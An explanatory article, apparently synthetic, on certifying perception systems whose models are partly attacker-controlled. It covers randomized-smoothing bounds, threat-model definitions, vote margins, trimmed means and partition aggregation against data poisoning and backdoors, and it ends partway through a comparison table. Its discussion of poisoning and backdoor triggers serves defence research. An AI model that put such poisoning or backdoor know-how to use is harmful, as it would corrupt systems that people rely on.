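# Attacks on a share of the models in a perception system: threat models and certification

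## What does it mean to attack a share of a system's perception models?

A perception system turns raw data, such as a camera image, into statements that other software can act on, such as "there is a stop sign ahead". Many of these systems run several machine-learning models on the same scene and combine the outputs. In an attack on a share of the models, an adversary controls what some of them output, say two out of five, while the rest work as intended. Researchers study how many models an adversary can control before the system's final answer changes, and whether anyone can prove a limit in advance. This work is part of machine-learning security, where researchers have known since about 2013 that tiny changes to an image can make an accurate classifier mislabel it.

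### Several models and a reasoner

Road signs are the usual example. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a system with three neural networks, one each for detecting stop signs, octagons and the word "STOP". Each is a sensing model, which turns raw input into one prediction, such as "octagon: 0.95", for a later stage to use. That stage, the reasoner, combines the predictions into a final answer. In this system it uses two rules: a stop sign is an octagon, and anything that bears the word "STOP" is a stop sign. The rules form a Markov logic network, a set of weighted logical rules that defines a probability for every combination of true and false statements, so breaking a rule makes an answer less probable without ruling it out.

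The system that Yang and colleagues tested was larger. It had 25 sensing models, 12 for types of German road sign and 13 for attributes such as the shape of the border. Their paper calls these models "sensors", but they are pieces of software that all read the same image, so a sensing model can be corrupted even when the camera works.

Other reasoners are much simpler. If five networks all detect stop signs, the system can take a vote or average their probabilities. Models that perform the same task form an ensemble. The road-sign system is a modular pipeline, because its models perform different but related tasks and the reasoner needs rules to relate their outputs. Yang and colleagues argue that this gives the pipeline an advantage, since an ensemble has only the information its members learned from data, whereas "stop signs are octagons" is a fact about the world that no attacker can alter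 by changing pixels. The advantage depends on the rule being true and the octagon detector being accurate, because even with a true rule, a poor detector will pull the system towards wrong answers.

### Perturbations and certificates

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input that an attacker chooses in order to produce a wrong output. In the classic case, the change is too small for a person to see. Proving anything about such changes requires a measure of their size, most commonly the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives examples for a perturbation of L2 size 1.0, computed after rescaling pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1. On the original scale, such a perturbation could change one pixel by 255, a hundred pixels by 25 each, or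 a thousand pixels by 8 each.

These budgets are small. A sticker that turns 100 pixel values from black to white has an L2 size of 10, ten times the largest perturbation in the road-sign experiments of Yang and colleagues, so a guarantee for size 1.0 does not cover that sticker.

One way to argue that a system withstands perturbations is to show that it has survived the attacks people have tried on it, which makes it an empirical defence. Cohen and colleagues point out that this shows only that a particular attack found no successful perturbation, and that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound. Tests on real vehicles have the same limitation. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack method, vehicle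 and the substitute model used to design the attack, 28 had no effect, though success reached 100% against some functions. The attacks seem to have failed partly because the cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed it, so an attack had to hide the sign at every moment when detection was possible, not just in a single frame. These 28 failures don't show that a better attack would also fail.

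A certificate is a proof that no attack within the threat model (the stated list of what the attacker can do) changes the system's answer on a given input. It covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they stay within the stated limits. Each certificate applies to only one input and shows only that the answer is stable, so a certified answer can still be wrong.

For that reason researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the answer is both correct and certified. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs, one classifier built by Cohen and colleagues labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly, and its certified accuracy was 49% for perturbations up to L2 size 0.5. The best certified accuracy they reached at size 3.0 was 12%. Methods have since improved, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour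 and colleagues, 2025) reports 74% at size 0.5 and 29% at size 3.0. Those two figures come from only 100 ImageNet images, so each could be off by several points.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. Attack tests give higher figures because some inputs are safe but cannot be proven safe, and others are vulnerable to attacks that the testers did not try. In tests on network intrusion detection software, *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found measured robustness above certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. Some of that gap is an artefact, because the measured figure excluded inputs that the classifier got wrong before any attack.

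### Randomized smoothing

The certificates of Cohen and colleagues, and those Yang and colleagues use for their sensing models, come from randomized smoothing, which needs no knowledge of a model's internals. The method adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of the input image and runs the model on the result. It repeats this many times with fresh noise and replaces the model's original output with the average of these outputs, p.

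Averaging helps because an attacker who shifts the image also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies around it. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old cloud and the new one overlap heavily, so the model is averaging over nearly the same images as before and p cannot move far. For a perturbation of L2 size at most C, the new average p′ satisfies

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{C}{\sigma}\right)\ \le\ p'\ \le\ \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{C}{\sigma}\right)$$

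Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of z, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share back to z.

The formula comes from finding the model that is easiest to attack when we know only that the average over the original cloud is p. Cohen and colleagues show that this worst-case model splits the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's shift, and outputs 1 on the near side and 0 on the far side. Along the direction of the shift, the cloud is a bell curve of width σ, so for the average to equal p, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from the centre. Moving the centre by C towards the boundary leaves a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) − C. Dividing by σ and applying Φ gives the lower bound. Because such a model could exist, nobody can derive a better bound from p alone.

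Cohen and colleagues proved this for models that output only a label, with p as the fraction of noisy copies that receive it. But a reasoner usually needs a probability from each sensing model. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) gave a version of the proof that covers any output between 0 and 1. They show that Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance, which implies the two-sided bound.

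Take a smoothed stop-sign model that outputs p = 0.9. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, the bounds work out as follows.

| Size of perturbation, C | Lowest possible output | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| σ | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 1.28σ | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| 2σ | 0.24 | above 0.999 |

At C = σ the lower bound is Φ(0.28), or about 0.61, so a system that reports a stop sign whenever the probability exceeds one half still gives the right answer. At C = 2σ the bound is Φ(−0.72), or about 0.24, which is too low to certify that answer. An attacker may not be able to push this particular network down to 0.24, but the bound doesn't rule it out. The bound reaches one half at C = 1.28σ. A more confident model stays certified at larger values of C. Starting from p = 0.99, the lower bound at 2σ is still 0.63.

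Raising σ reduces C/σ, but the added noise also obscures the sign. The ImageNet models of Cohen and colleagues correctly classified 67% of unaltered images at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. An operator therefore has to trade accuracy on ordinary images for guarantees against larger perturbations.

The certificates are also subject to statistical error, because nobody can compute p exactly for a large neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a lower estimate cautious enough to leave at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. In a pipeline, every sensing model needs its own estimate, and one bad estimate can invalidate the final guarantee. Yang and colleagues therefore divided the 0.1% among their models, so with 25 models each is allowed an error probability of about 0.004%.

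### Fooling one model out of several

Once every sensing model has a bound, the reasoner can use the whole range that the bound allows for each attacked model, and the ordinary output for each model the attacker cannot reach. The result then depends directly on how many models are attacked. Suppose three smoothed models each output 0.9 for "stop sign", the reasoner averages them, and the attacker can perturb a model's input by 2σ. If one model is attacked, the average can fall no lower than 0.68, so the answer is still "stop sign". If two are attacked, it can fall to 0.46, and the certificate fails.

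In a modular pipeline, it also matters which models the attacker fools, because the rules linking their outputs apply in only one direction. Suppose a pipeline has three models and two rules: anything with the word "STOP" on it is a stop sign, and every stop sign is an octagon. To hide a stop sign, the attacker must fool both the stop-sign model and the word detector, because detecting "STOP" would move the final answer back toward a stop sign. Detecting an octagon would not, since the rules allow other signs to be octagons. To make a rectangular speed-limit sign pass for a stop sign, the attacker must fool the stop-sign model and the octagon detector, but not the word detector, because the rules don't require a stop sign to have the word on it.

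In *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) tested a similar system with physical-style attacks on stop signs, computed against the main sign classifier. That classifier alone was right on 5% of the attacked images. When rules joined it to auxiliary models for shape, colour and content, accuracy on those images rose to 87.5%, and accuracy on clean images stayed at 100%. The gain is large, but it was measured without a certificate, and the attack was not designed to fool the auxiliary models. The test set was probably small too, as every accuracy in that comparison is a multiple of 2.5%, which would fit about 40 images. Their theory assumes that, once the true label is fixed, the models make their mistakes independently. An attacker could violate this assumption by altering the image, since all the models read it.

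*End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) is an earlier paper from the group behind the 25-model system. It points out that to make a system report a cat where there is none, an attacker may have to fool the animal detector as well as the cat detector. The reasoner has some chance of correcting the error as long as the attacker cannot corrupt all the models in a logically consistent way. Corrupting more models makes an attack more likely to succeed but also more likely to be detected, so the paper considers attackers who control different shares of the models.

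The 2022 road-sign results show how much the pipeline still helps when an attack can affect every model. The perturbation applied to the image that all 25 models read, and the certificate assumed the worst case for each model at the same time, which a single perturbation may not be able to cause. With the best noise level chosen for each method, the pipeline raised certified accuracy over a single smoothed classifier from 90.8% to 96.0% at L2 size 0.12, and from 61.7% to 62.5% at size 1.0.

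## How is the attacked share written into a threat model?

The 2022 road-sign certificate assumed that the attacker could perturb all 25 models. To certify a system against an attacker who can perturb only some of its models, researchers have to define "some", and their definitions differ. "Certified with 20% of the models attacked" can therefore describe guarantees of very different strength.

### What a definition has to settle

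A threat model first specifies the number of models under attack, f, out of n in total. The attack ratio is α = f/n. The attack set is the particular models under attack, such as the octagon detector and the word detector. Two attackers with the same attack ratio can do very different damage, because some models' outputs are easier to change than others. Suppose that two smoothed models output 0.9 and 0.99 for "stop sign", and that an attacker can perturb the input of one of them by σ. Under the smoothing bound, the 0.9 can fall to 0.61, but the 0.99 can fall only to 0.91. The threat model therefore also has to state whether the attacker chooses the attack set or it is drawn at random.

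The threat model also has to state what the attacker can do to an attacked model. Under bounded corruption, the attacker can change the model's input or output by at most a stated amount, which fits an attacker who alters pixels. Under arbitrary corruption, the attacker can make the model output anything, which fits an attacker who has replaced the model's software or taken over its connection to the reasoner.

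A threat model also specifies whether the attack set can change from one input to the next and whether the defender knows f. Almost nobody assumes that the defender knows the attack set, since the reasoner could then ignore the attacked models.

### Bounded corruption

In their 2020 preprint, Yang and colleagues use bounded corruption. Their attacker knows the sensing models in full, and a random draw picks α percent of them as the attack set A. If X is the original input and pᵢ is the output of model i, the reasoner receives

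$$\begin{cases} p_i(X+\eta_i)\ \text{ with }\ \|\eta_i\|_2\le C_I & \text{if model } i \text{ is in } A\\ p_i(X) & \text{if model } i \text{ is not in } A\end{cases}$$

Here ηᵢ is the perturbation and C_I is its maximum L2 norm. Randomized smoothing turns this limit on inputs into a range of outputs. A certificate has to hold for every combination of outputs the models in A could produce.

The definition fits a camera system poorly, because a change to the image reaches every model. To perturb the input of only five of 25 models, an attacker would need access after the system has made separate copies of the image. The preprint's formal definition of robustness adds a single perturbation to the shared input, and the attack ratio first appears in the experiments. Yang and colleagues dropped the attack ratio from the main text of the published version.

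A percentage also may not correspond to a whole number of models. The preprint's experiments use 25 sensing models and include attack ratios of 10% and 50%, which give 2.5 and 12.5 attacked models. Rounding matters more at 50%, because 12 models are a minority and 13 are a majority. One could also read 10% as each model's independent chance of being attacked, but then about 7% of draws would contain no attacked model. Stating f and n avoids the ambiguity.

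The limit can apply to outputs instead of inputs. In a test on financial news, Yang and colleagues had no good way to certify models that read text, so they assumed a maximum change in each sensing model's output. This assumption makes the reasoner's part of the proof possible, but it doesn't establish how much an attacker would have to alter an article to cause that change. If the assumed maximum is 1, the attacker can turn any probability into any other, which is arbitrary corruption.

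### Arbitrary corruption

Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Inference*, give a full definition of arbitrary corruption. They consider a server that sends each query to n models belonging to different parties and combines the replies. Each reply is a list of probabilities, one per class, that add up to 1. When the query is x, an honest model i replies with hᵢ(x), and the server may receive any member of the set

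$$\Gamma_f(x)=\left\{(z_1,\dots,z_n)\ :\ z_i=h_i(x)\ \text{for every } i \text{ in some group } H \text{ of at least } n-f \text{ models}\right\}$$

where each zᵢ is a valid list of probabilities. With three models and f = 1, for example, Γ contains every set of three replies in which at least two are honest. The third can be anything, including the honest reply, so the definition covers "at most f" attacked models as well as exactly f. The server does not know which models belong to H, and the attack set may change with every query. Dhasade and colleagues require f to be below n/2, so honest models always form a majority.

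The requirement that replies be valid probabilities greatly limits the damage. If the server averages the replies of three models, one corrupted model can move the average probability of a class by at most a third. It could move an average of raw scores to any value, because raw scores have no upper limit. Dhasade and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tested an earlier defence that works on raw scores. They used CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, with one attacker among 17 models. When the attacker reversed its scores and multiplied them by 16, accuracy fell almost to that of random guessing.

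The definition leads directly to a measure of worst-case error. Let ψ be the reasoner and y the correct answer. The loss on a query is

$$\ell^{\text{adv}}_{\psi}(x,y)=\max_{z\in\Gamma_f(x)}\mathbb{1}\{\psi(z)\neq y\}$$

which equals 1 if any allowed set of replies produces a wrong answer, and 0 if none does. The share of queries with a loss of 0 is the system's accuracy against the strongest possible attack.

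Attack tests give an upper bound on that share, because each test covers only some members of Γ. Dhasade and colleagues corrupted 4 of 17 models in each of six attacks. On CIFAR-10, a plain average of the models was 65.4% accurate under the mildest attack and 24.6% accurate under the most damaging one. They also prove a bound for the trimmed average, an alternative to the plain average, that holds for every member of Γ.

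Their tests on larger systems show why f and α both need reporting. On CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes, the lowest accuracy of their own trained reasoner across the six attacks was 33.2% with 10 models, 38.6% with 17 and 50.7% with 25. The number of attackers (f) in those tests was 3, 4 and 5, so the attack ratio (α) fell from 30% to 20% as the system grew, and the higher accuracy could be due to the larger system, the lower ratio or both.

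### Which certificates imply which others

A certificate for one threat model also holds for a second if the first allows every attack that the second does. A certificate against any five attacked models therefore covers any four, because the attacker can always leave one model alone. A certificate against arbitrary corruption of an attack set covers bounded corruption of the same set, whatever the value of C_I. A certificate that holds when every model can move by its full bounded range covers every smaller attack set at the same C_I. A system that has the 2022 road-sign certificate on an image therefore needs no separate proof for an attack ratio of 20%, though a proof for 20% might succeed on images where the 2022 certificate fails.

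Bounded corruption of all the models and arbitrary corruption of a few are not related in this way. In the earlier example, three smoothed stop-sign models each output 0.9, and the threshold for their average is 0.5.

| Attack | Lowest possible average | Certified? |
|---|---|---|
| All three inputs perturbed by σ | 0.61 | Yes |
| One model arbitrarily corrupted | 0.60 | Yes |
| All three inputs perturbed by 2σ | 0.24 | No |
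| Two models arbitrarily corrupted | 0.30 | No |
| All three inputs perturbed by σ, and one model arbitrarily corrupted | 0.41 | No |

A system that survives either a small change to the image or the loss of one model may still fail if an attacker causes both. Someone who expects both attacks needs a certificate that covers the combination. The definition of Dhasade and colleagues doesn't provide one, because it assumes that the honest models receive an unaltered query.

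### Random and worst-case attack sets

With 25 models and an attack ratio of 20%, the attacker controls five models, and there are

$$\binom{25}{5}=53{,}130$$

possible attack sets. A worst-case certificate has to hold for all of them. A random draw, as in the 2020 preprint, tests one at a time. Even an experiment that drew a fresh set for each of 1,000 images would try fewer than 2% of the sets, and each of those on a single image.

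Results on sampled sets of attacked models prove nothing about the sets that were not sampled. Suppose an attacker can hide a stop sign from a 25-model pipeline only by fooling two particular models, the stop-sign model and the word detector. A random set of five contains both one time in 30, so an experiment with random sets would find the system safe in about 97% of draws. An attacker who chose the set would include both models and succeed every time.

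Sampling more sets narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If 1,000 random sets all leave the answer on an image unchanged, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about 0.3% of the 53,130 possible sets would change it. That could still be about 159 sets, any one of which is enough for an attacker.

Checking every set separately is possible for small systems, but the computing time rises quickly. In their 2022 experiments, Yang and colleagues needed 5.39 seconds to certify one image with 25 models. At that rate, checking 53,130 sets would take more than three days per image, although the smoothed outputs need computing only once and much of the work could be shared. With 12 attacked models out of 25, the number of sets rises to 5,200,300. Some reasoners don't require checking every set. For a plain average, the worst attack set consists of the f models whose outputs can fall furthest, so sorting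 the models by how far their outputs can fall is enough to find it.

Dhasade and colleagues faced the same large number of possible attack sets when they trained a neural network to act as the reasoner. They wanted to train it on the worst attack for each example, which meant searching over those sets. Choosing four attackers out of 17 gives 57,120 possibilities if the order of the models matters and 2,380 if it doesn't, so they used a network whose answer does not depend on the order. Even then, they drew only a small random sample of attack sets at each training step. Sampling is reasonable for training, which needs useful examples rather than a proof, but the highest loss in a sample can be lower than the true maximum.

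Results on random sets estimate how often a system would stay safe if faults struck its models at random, as some hardware failures might. They overestimate how safe the system is against an attacker who can study it.

### Attack sets that change over time

Dhasade and colleagues let the attack set change with every query. In research on Byzantine sensors, whose messages an adversary fully controls, the attack set is often fixed. These sensors are usually physical measuring devices, but the definitions also apply to sensing models if "measurement" means "model output".

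Ren, Yan and Mo (2017), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Byzantine Sensors*, study a system that uses repeated sensor measurements to decide between two possible states. The attacker picks a fixed set of sensors and can alter only their measurements. The changes can be arbitrary and coordinated across sensors, and the attacker may also leave a captured sensor alone for a while.

Ren and colleagues give two practical reasons for assuming that the set of captured sensors is fixed. If the set changed while the number of captured sensors stayed the same, the attacker would have to give up sensors it had already captured, which they don't consider sensible. They also consider a fixed set reasonable when capturing a new sensor takes a long time compared with the period under study.

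Chang, Hu and Tomlin (2015), in *Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks*, argue the opposite. They cite security research on traffic-light networks, in which an attacker who gained access at one point could send commands to any intersection. A driver with that access would want to switch each light along the route to green in turn. Both arguments can be right, because they concern different limits on the attacker. If the limit is how many devices the attacker can capture, captured devices accumulate and f has to cover all of them. If the attacker can reach every device but can manipulate only a few at once, the set of manipulated devices will change over time.

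A defence built for a fixed set of attacked sensors can fail badly when the set changes. Chang and colleagues describe one such method, which explains past measurements by assuming that as few sensors as possible were ever corrupted. Suppose that a system has four sensors and the attacker corrupts a different one at each of four time steps. By the end, all four have given false measurements, so the method has no uncorrupted sensor to rely on. Chang and colleagues instead count corrupted measurements. Only four of the 16 are false, so their method can rely on the correct majority. They prove that, for the linear systems they study, it can correct as many simultaneous attacks as the fixed-set method, even though it allows the attacked set to change.

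Treating each moment separately, without using past measurements, fails for many physical systems, because a single round of measurements may not contain enough information to work out the system's state, even without an attack. An image classifier usually avoids this problem because each image contains the information it needs. If a certificate covers every attack set of size f on each image, it makes no difference whether the set changes between images. It does matter when the reasoner uses memory, for instance by giving more weight to models that have been reliable. Dhasade and colleagues reject a defence that tracks past behaviour because, in their threat model, a model's past replies give no information about its next one.

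*Detection of Sensor Attack and Resilient State Estimation* (2018) takes a middle position: the attack set may change, but at any moment at least n − f sensors must have been free of attack for a stated number of seconds. The defender then has a stretch of clean data from enough sensors but doesn't know which ones they are. One method in the paper tests every group of n − f sensors at every instant, which with 25 sensors and f = 5 again means 53,130 groups.

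A fixed set gives the defender time to identify the attacked sensors. In *Resilient Set-based State Estimation for Linear Time-Invariant Systems Using Zonotopes* (2022), the guarantee holds even if the attacker changes the set at any time, but the scheme for identifying attacked sensors requires the set to stay the same.

### Whether the defender knows the number

Most of these definitions give the defender a value for f. Ren and colleagues assume that the defender knows how many sensors are compromised but not which ones. An upper limit on that number is enough, because they design for the worst case, and a defence against the worst set of exactly f sensors also covers smaller sets.

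*Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (Niazi, Chong and colleagues, 2023) assumes the defender knows only that the attacker can corrupt at most f of the n sensors at a time, where f can be as high as n − 1. To tolerate this many corrupted sensors, the method returns a range of possible states instead of a single estimate. It works only if the remaining sensors together provide enough information to determine the state.

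Ren and colleagues suggest that the limit on attacked sensors could reflect prior knowledge of how secure each sensor is, or that the operator could choose how many bad sensors the system should tolerate. A higher limit tends to make the system perform worse when nobody is attacking it. For example, a trimmed average discards the f highest and f lowest values before averaging, so with 25 models it uses 15 outputs when f = 5 and only one when f = 12. A lower limit keeps more information, but the guarantee no longer applies if the attacker controls more models than the limit allows.

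The table below uses f and n throughout, although several of the papers use other letters.

| Definition | Attack set | What the attacker can do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2020 preprint | α percent of the models, drawn at random | Perturb each model's input by up to C_I | Attackers who choose their targets; larger perturbations; hijacked models |
| Yang and colleagues, 2022 paper | All n models | Perturb the shared input by up to C_I | Larger perturbations; hijacked models |
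| Dhasade and colleagues | Any f models, with f below n/2; may change with each query | Return any valid list of probabilities | Corrupted majorities; changes to the query itself |
| Ren and colleagues | Any f sensors, fixed over time | Report any value | Attackers who move from sensor to sensor |
| Chang and colleagues | Any f sensors at each moment; may change | Report any value | Ordinary measurement noise, which they handle with a separate filter |
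| Niazi and colleagues | Any f sensors at each moment, with f up to n − 1; may change | Report any value | Systems in which the remaining sensors cannot determine the state; noise beyond known limits |

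## How many corrupted models can a vote or an average survive?

A certificate against f arbitrarily corrupted models can rely only on the other n − f models. For a vote, the proof consists of counting votes.

### The margin a vote needs

Suppose that n models each vote for one answer, and the answer with the most votes wins. The winner has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂. The most an attacker can do with one model is to take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the margin by two. After f such switches the winner has v₁ − f votes and the runner-up has v₂ + f, so the winner stays ahead whenever

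$$v_1-v_2>2f$$

Any other use of a corrupted model does less harm than switching its vote from the winner to the runner-up. Switching a vote from the winner to a third answer narrows the winner's margin over the runner-up by only one, and corrupting a model that already votes for the runner-up does not narrow it at all. The third answer starts further behind than the runner-up, so it cannot overtake the winner with fewer corrupted models.

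If 25 models cast 18 votes for "stop sign", 5 for "no entry" and 2 for "speed limit", "stop sign" leads by 13 votes. An attacker who controls six of the models (24%) can move six votes from "stop sign" to "no entry", but "stop sign" still wins 12 to 11. With seven models (28%), the attacker can make "no entry" win 12 to 11.

A margin of exactly 2f lets the attacker force a tie, so the outcome depends on how the system breaks ties. If the margin is any smaller, an attacker who can choose the attack set always succeeds, so no better rule exists for a worst-case attacker. The rule is pessimistic for random attack sets. In this example, an attacker with seven models can change the answer outright only if all seven are stop-sign voters, which is true of 31,824 of the 480,700 possible sets, or about 7%.

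A unanimous vote gives the largest possible margin, n, so f must always be below n/2. With 25 models, the limit is 12. No other reasoner can tolerate corruption of more than half the models without further assumptions.

The rule also applies to the votes the operator sees, which an attack may already have changed. These observed votes differ from the honest votes in at most f places, so if their margin is above 2f, the honest votes must have the same winner. The system can therefore check the margin for each answer and switch to a cautious action, such as slowing the car, when it is too small. This guarantee assumes the honest votes are fixed, so if the attacker can also alter the image, each honest model needs its own smoothing certificate.

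Sometimes only certain wrong answers are dangerous. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) count how many corruptions an attacker needs to force one specific answer. They study language models whose training data an attacker may have altered, but they also assume that a corrupted model can vote for anything, so their counting method applies to road signs too. In the example above, seven corruptions are enough to make "no entry" win, but "speed limit" needs nine, which would give it 11 votes against 9 for "stop sign".

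The difference is larger when two harmless answers are close. Suppose that 25 models cast 12 votes for "stop sign", 12 for "no entry" and 1 for "speed limit". The ordinary margin is zero, so there is no certificate. But to make "speed limit" win, the attacker has to bring both leaders below it, which takes eight corruptions and leaves the count at 8, 8 and 9. If the car would stop for either leading answer, eight is the relevant number for its designers.

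### From single images to a curve

Certified accuracy at f is the share of test images on which the correct answer wins by a margin above 2f. The table below shows an invented example with ten test images and 25 models.

| Image | Votes for the correct answer | Votes for the strongest wrong answer | Margin | Most corruptions survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 12 |
| 2 | 24 | 1 | 23 | 11 |
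| 3 | 22 | 2 | 20 | 9 |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 16 | 7 |
| 5 | 18 | 5 | 13 | 6 |
| 6 | 17 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| 7 | 15 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | 13 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | 12 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 15 | wrong answer | none |

Counting the images that survive each number of corruptions gives the curve.

| Corrupted models, f | Certified accuracy | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | █████████ |
| 1 | 80% | ████████ |
| 2 | 70% | ███████ |
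| 3–4 | 60% | ██████ |
| 5–6 | 50% | █████ |
| 7 | 40% | ████ |
| 8–9 | 30% | ███ |
| 10–11 | 20% | ██ |
| 12 | 10% | █ |
| 13 or more | 0% | |

The curve starts at ordinary accuracy when f = 0 and drops each time f becomes too large for an image's margin. Two systems with the same ordinary accuracy can therefore have very different curves. Image 10 never counts because its answer is wrong, even though that answer has a margin of seven and would survive three corruptions.

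The curve also describes an attacker who can choose a different set of models to attack for each image. An attacker who controls the same six models for every image would usually do less damage, because the best six for image 5 may be a poor choice for image 6.

### Poisoned training data

When the attack comes through the training data, the defender can limit how many models it corrupts by deciding which model learns from which data. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) do this against data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training examples so that the trained model makes mistakes of the attacker's choosing. They split the training set into n disjoint parts, train one model on each part and take a vote. An attacker who adds or removes f examples can then affect at most f models. The proof makes the worst-case assumption that one bad example lets the attacker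 dictate a model's vote, so the rule v₁ − v₂ > 2f applies unchanged.

The proof works only if each example is assigned to a part based on that example alone. Otherwise an attacker could insert one example and shift all the others into different parts. Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values of each image, divide the sum by n and use the remainder to pick the part. Training also has to be exactly repeatable, or a model could change its vote when its data had not changed. They therefore sort each part before training and fix the random seed. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, one removal and one addition, because the altered version may land in a different part.

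The method was tested on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and a 43-class benchmark of German traffic signs. In the table, the certified attack size is the number of added or removed examples at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

| Benchmark | Models | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of single models | Certified attack size | As a share of the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 77.0% | 448 | 37% |
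| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 49.5% | 509 | 17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 56.4% | 9 | 18% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 5 | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 73.9% | 20 | 40% |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 35.6% | 4 | 4% |

Adding models raises the limit of n/2 on how many corrupted models a vote can survive, but it leaves less training data for each one. Going from 50 traffic-sign models to 100 cut the training images per model from about 784 to 392. Individual models became much less accurate and agreed less often, and the certified attack size fell from 20 images to 4. Even 20 images is only about 0.05% of the 39,209 in the training set.

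An attacker who can change only the labels is much easier to certify against. The images are still trustworthy, so every model can learn visual features from all of them and take only the labels from its own part of the training data. With this variant, 400 traffic-sign models reached 95.8% accuracy, and half of the test images had certificates against 176 changed labels.

The certificate extends to backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later shows it to the system. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), this holds only if the pattern is harmless to models trained on clean data. Partition aggregation gives no protection against a pattern, such as a sticker, that also fools clean models, because it would affect all n models at once.

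*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several models in a fixed pattern. This gives each model more data but lets one bad example affect several models. The paper reports stronger certificates overall. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poisoning any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is right, finite aggregation and the earlier method it extends both come within a constant factor of that limit, provided they train each model in the most data-efficient way. That factor can still be large in practice.

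Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, found such a difference by dropping the assumption that one bad label is enough to control a model's vote. For each model and each class, they calculate how many labels an attacker would have to flip to make that model vote for that class. Then they find the fewest flips, across all the models, that would let another class overtake the winner. They show that this search takes polynomial time, so it stays practical with many models.

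Suppose five models vote 4 to 1 between two classes. An attacker has to switch two of the four majority votes to change the result, so counting votes alone certifies the answer against one flipped label. If the two easiest of those four models to switch need 6 and 9 flipped labels, the attacker needs 15 flips, and a certificate that uses these numbers covers 14.

With ten models on CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified the median correctly classified image against 219 flipped labels, whereas the plain count could never exceed five. With 1,000 models, their figure fell to 173. On MNIST, it fell from 356 with 12 models to 82 with 1,200. In their tests, a single model trained on all the data often had much higher certified accuracy than the vote. This suggests that partition aggregation can lose robustness by splitting the data.

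These figures apply to idealised networks of infinite width, for which the effect of a flipped label can be calculated. Real networks behave more like this ideal as their layers get wider, so for them the certificates are approximations. The improvement also does not help against a hijacked model. An attacker who has replaced a model's software can dictate its vote directly, so the plain count is already exact.

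### Averages and trimmed averages

A vote discards each model's confidence. If the reasoner averages the models' probabilities instead, a similar rule holds, where the margin is the gap between the two highest averages. A corrupted model can narrow this margin by at most 2/n, by moving a probability of 1 from the leading class to the runner-up. The leading class therefore stays ahead after f corruptions if the margin exceeds 2f/n, or 2α. The vote rule is the special case in which every model gives one class a probability of 1.

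A trimmed average limits the influence of extreme outputs. For each class, the reasoner sorts the n probabilities, discards the f lowest and the f highest, and averages the rest:

$$\text{TM}(p_1,\dots,p_n)=\frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{i=f+1}^{n-f}p_{(i)}$$

Here p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest of the n probabilities. The answer is the class with the highest trimmed average. Researchers call this average the coordinate-wise trimmed mean because the reasoner sorts the probabilities separately for each class. It may discard a model's probability for "stop sign" and keep that model's probability for "no entry".

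The worst attack on the leading class replaces its f highest probabilities with 0. Trimming then removes the zeros and the f highest remaining values. This leaves the n − 2f lowest original probabilities, so the trimmed average can't fall below their average. With only two classes, the answer stays the same as long as that average is above one half.

The table gives the largest number of corrupted models that each of the three reasoners can survive in two invented cases. In both cases, 25 models decide between "stop sign" and "no stop sign".

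| Probabilities for "stop sign" | Vote | Plain average | Trimmed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 models at 0.60, 7 at 0.40 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
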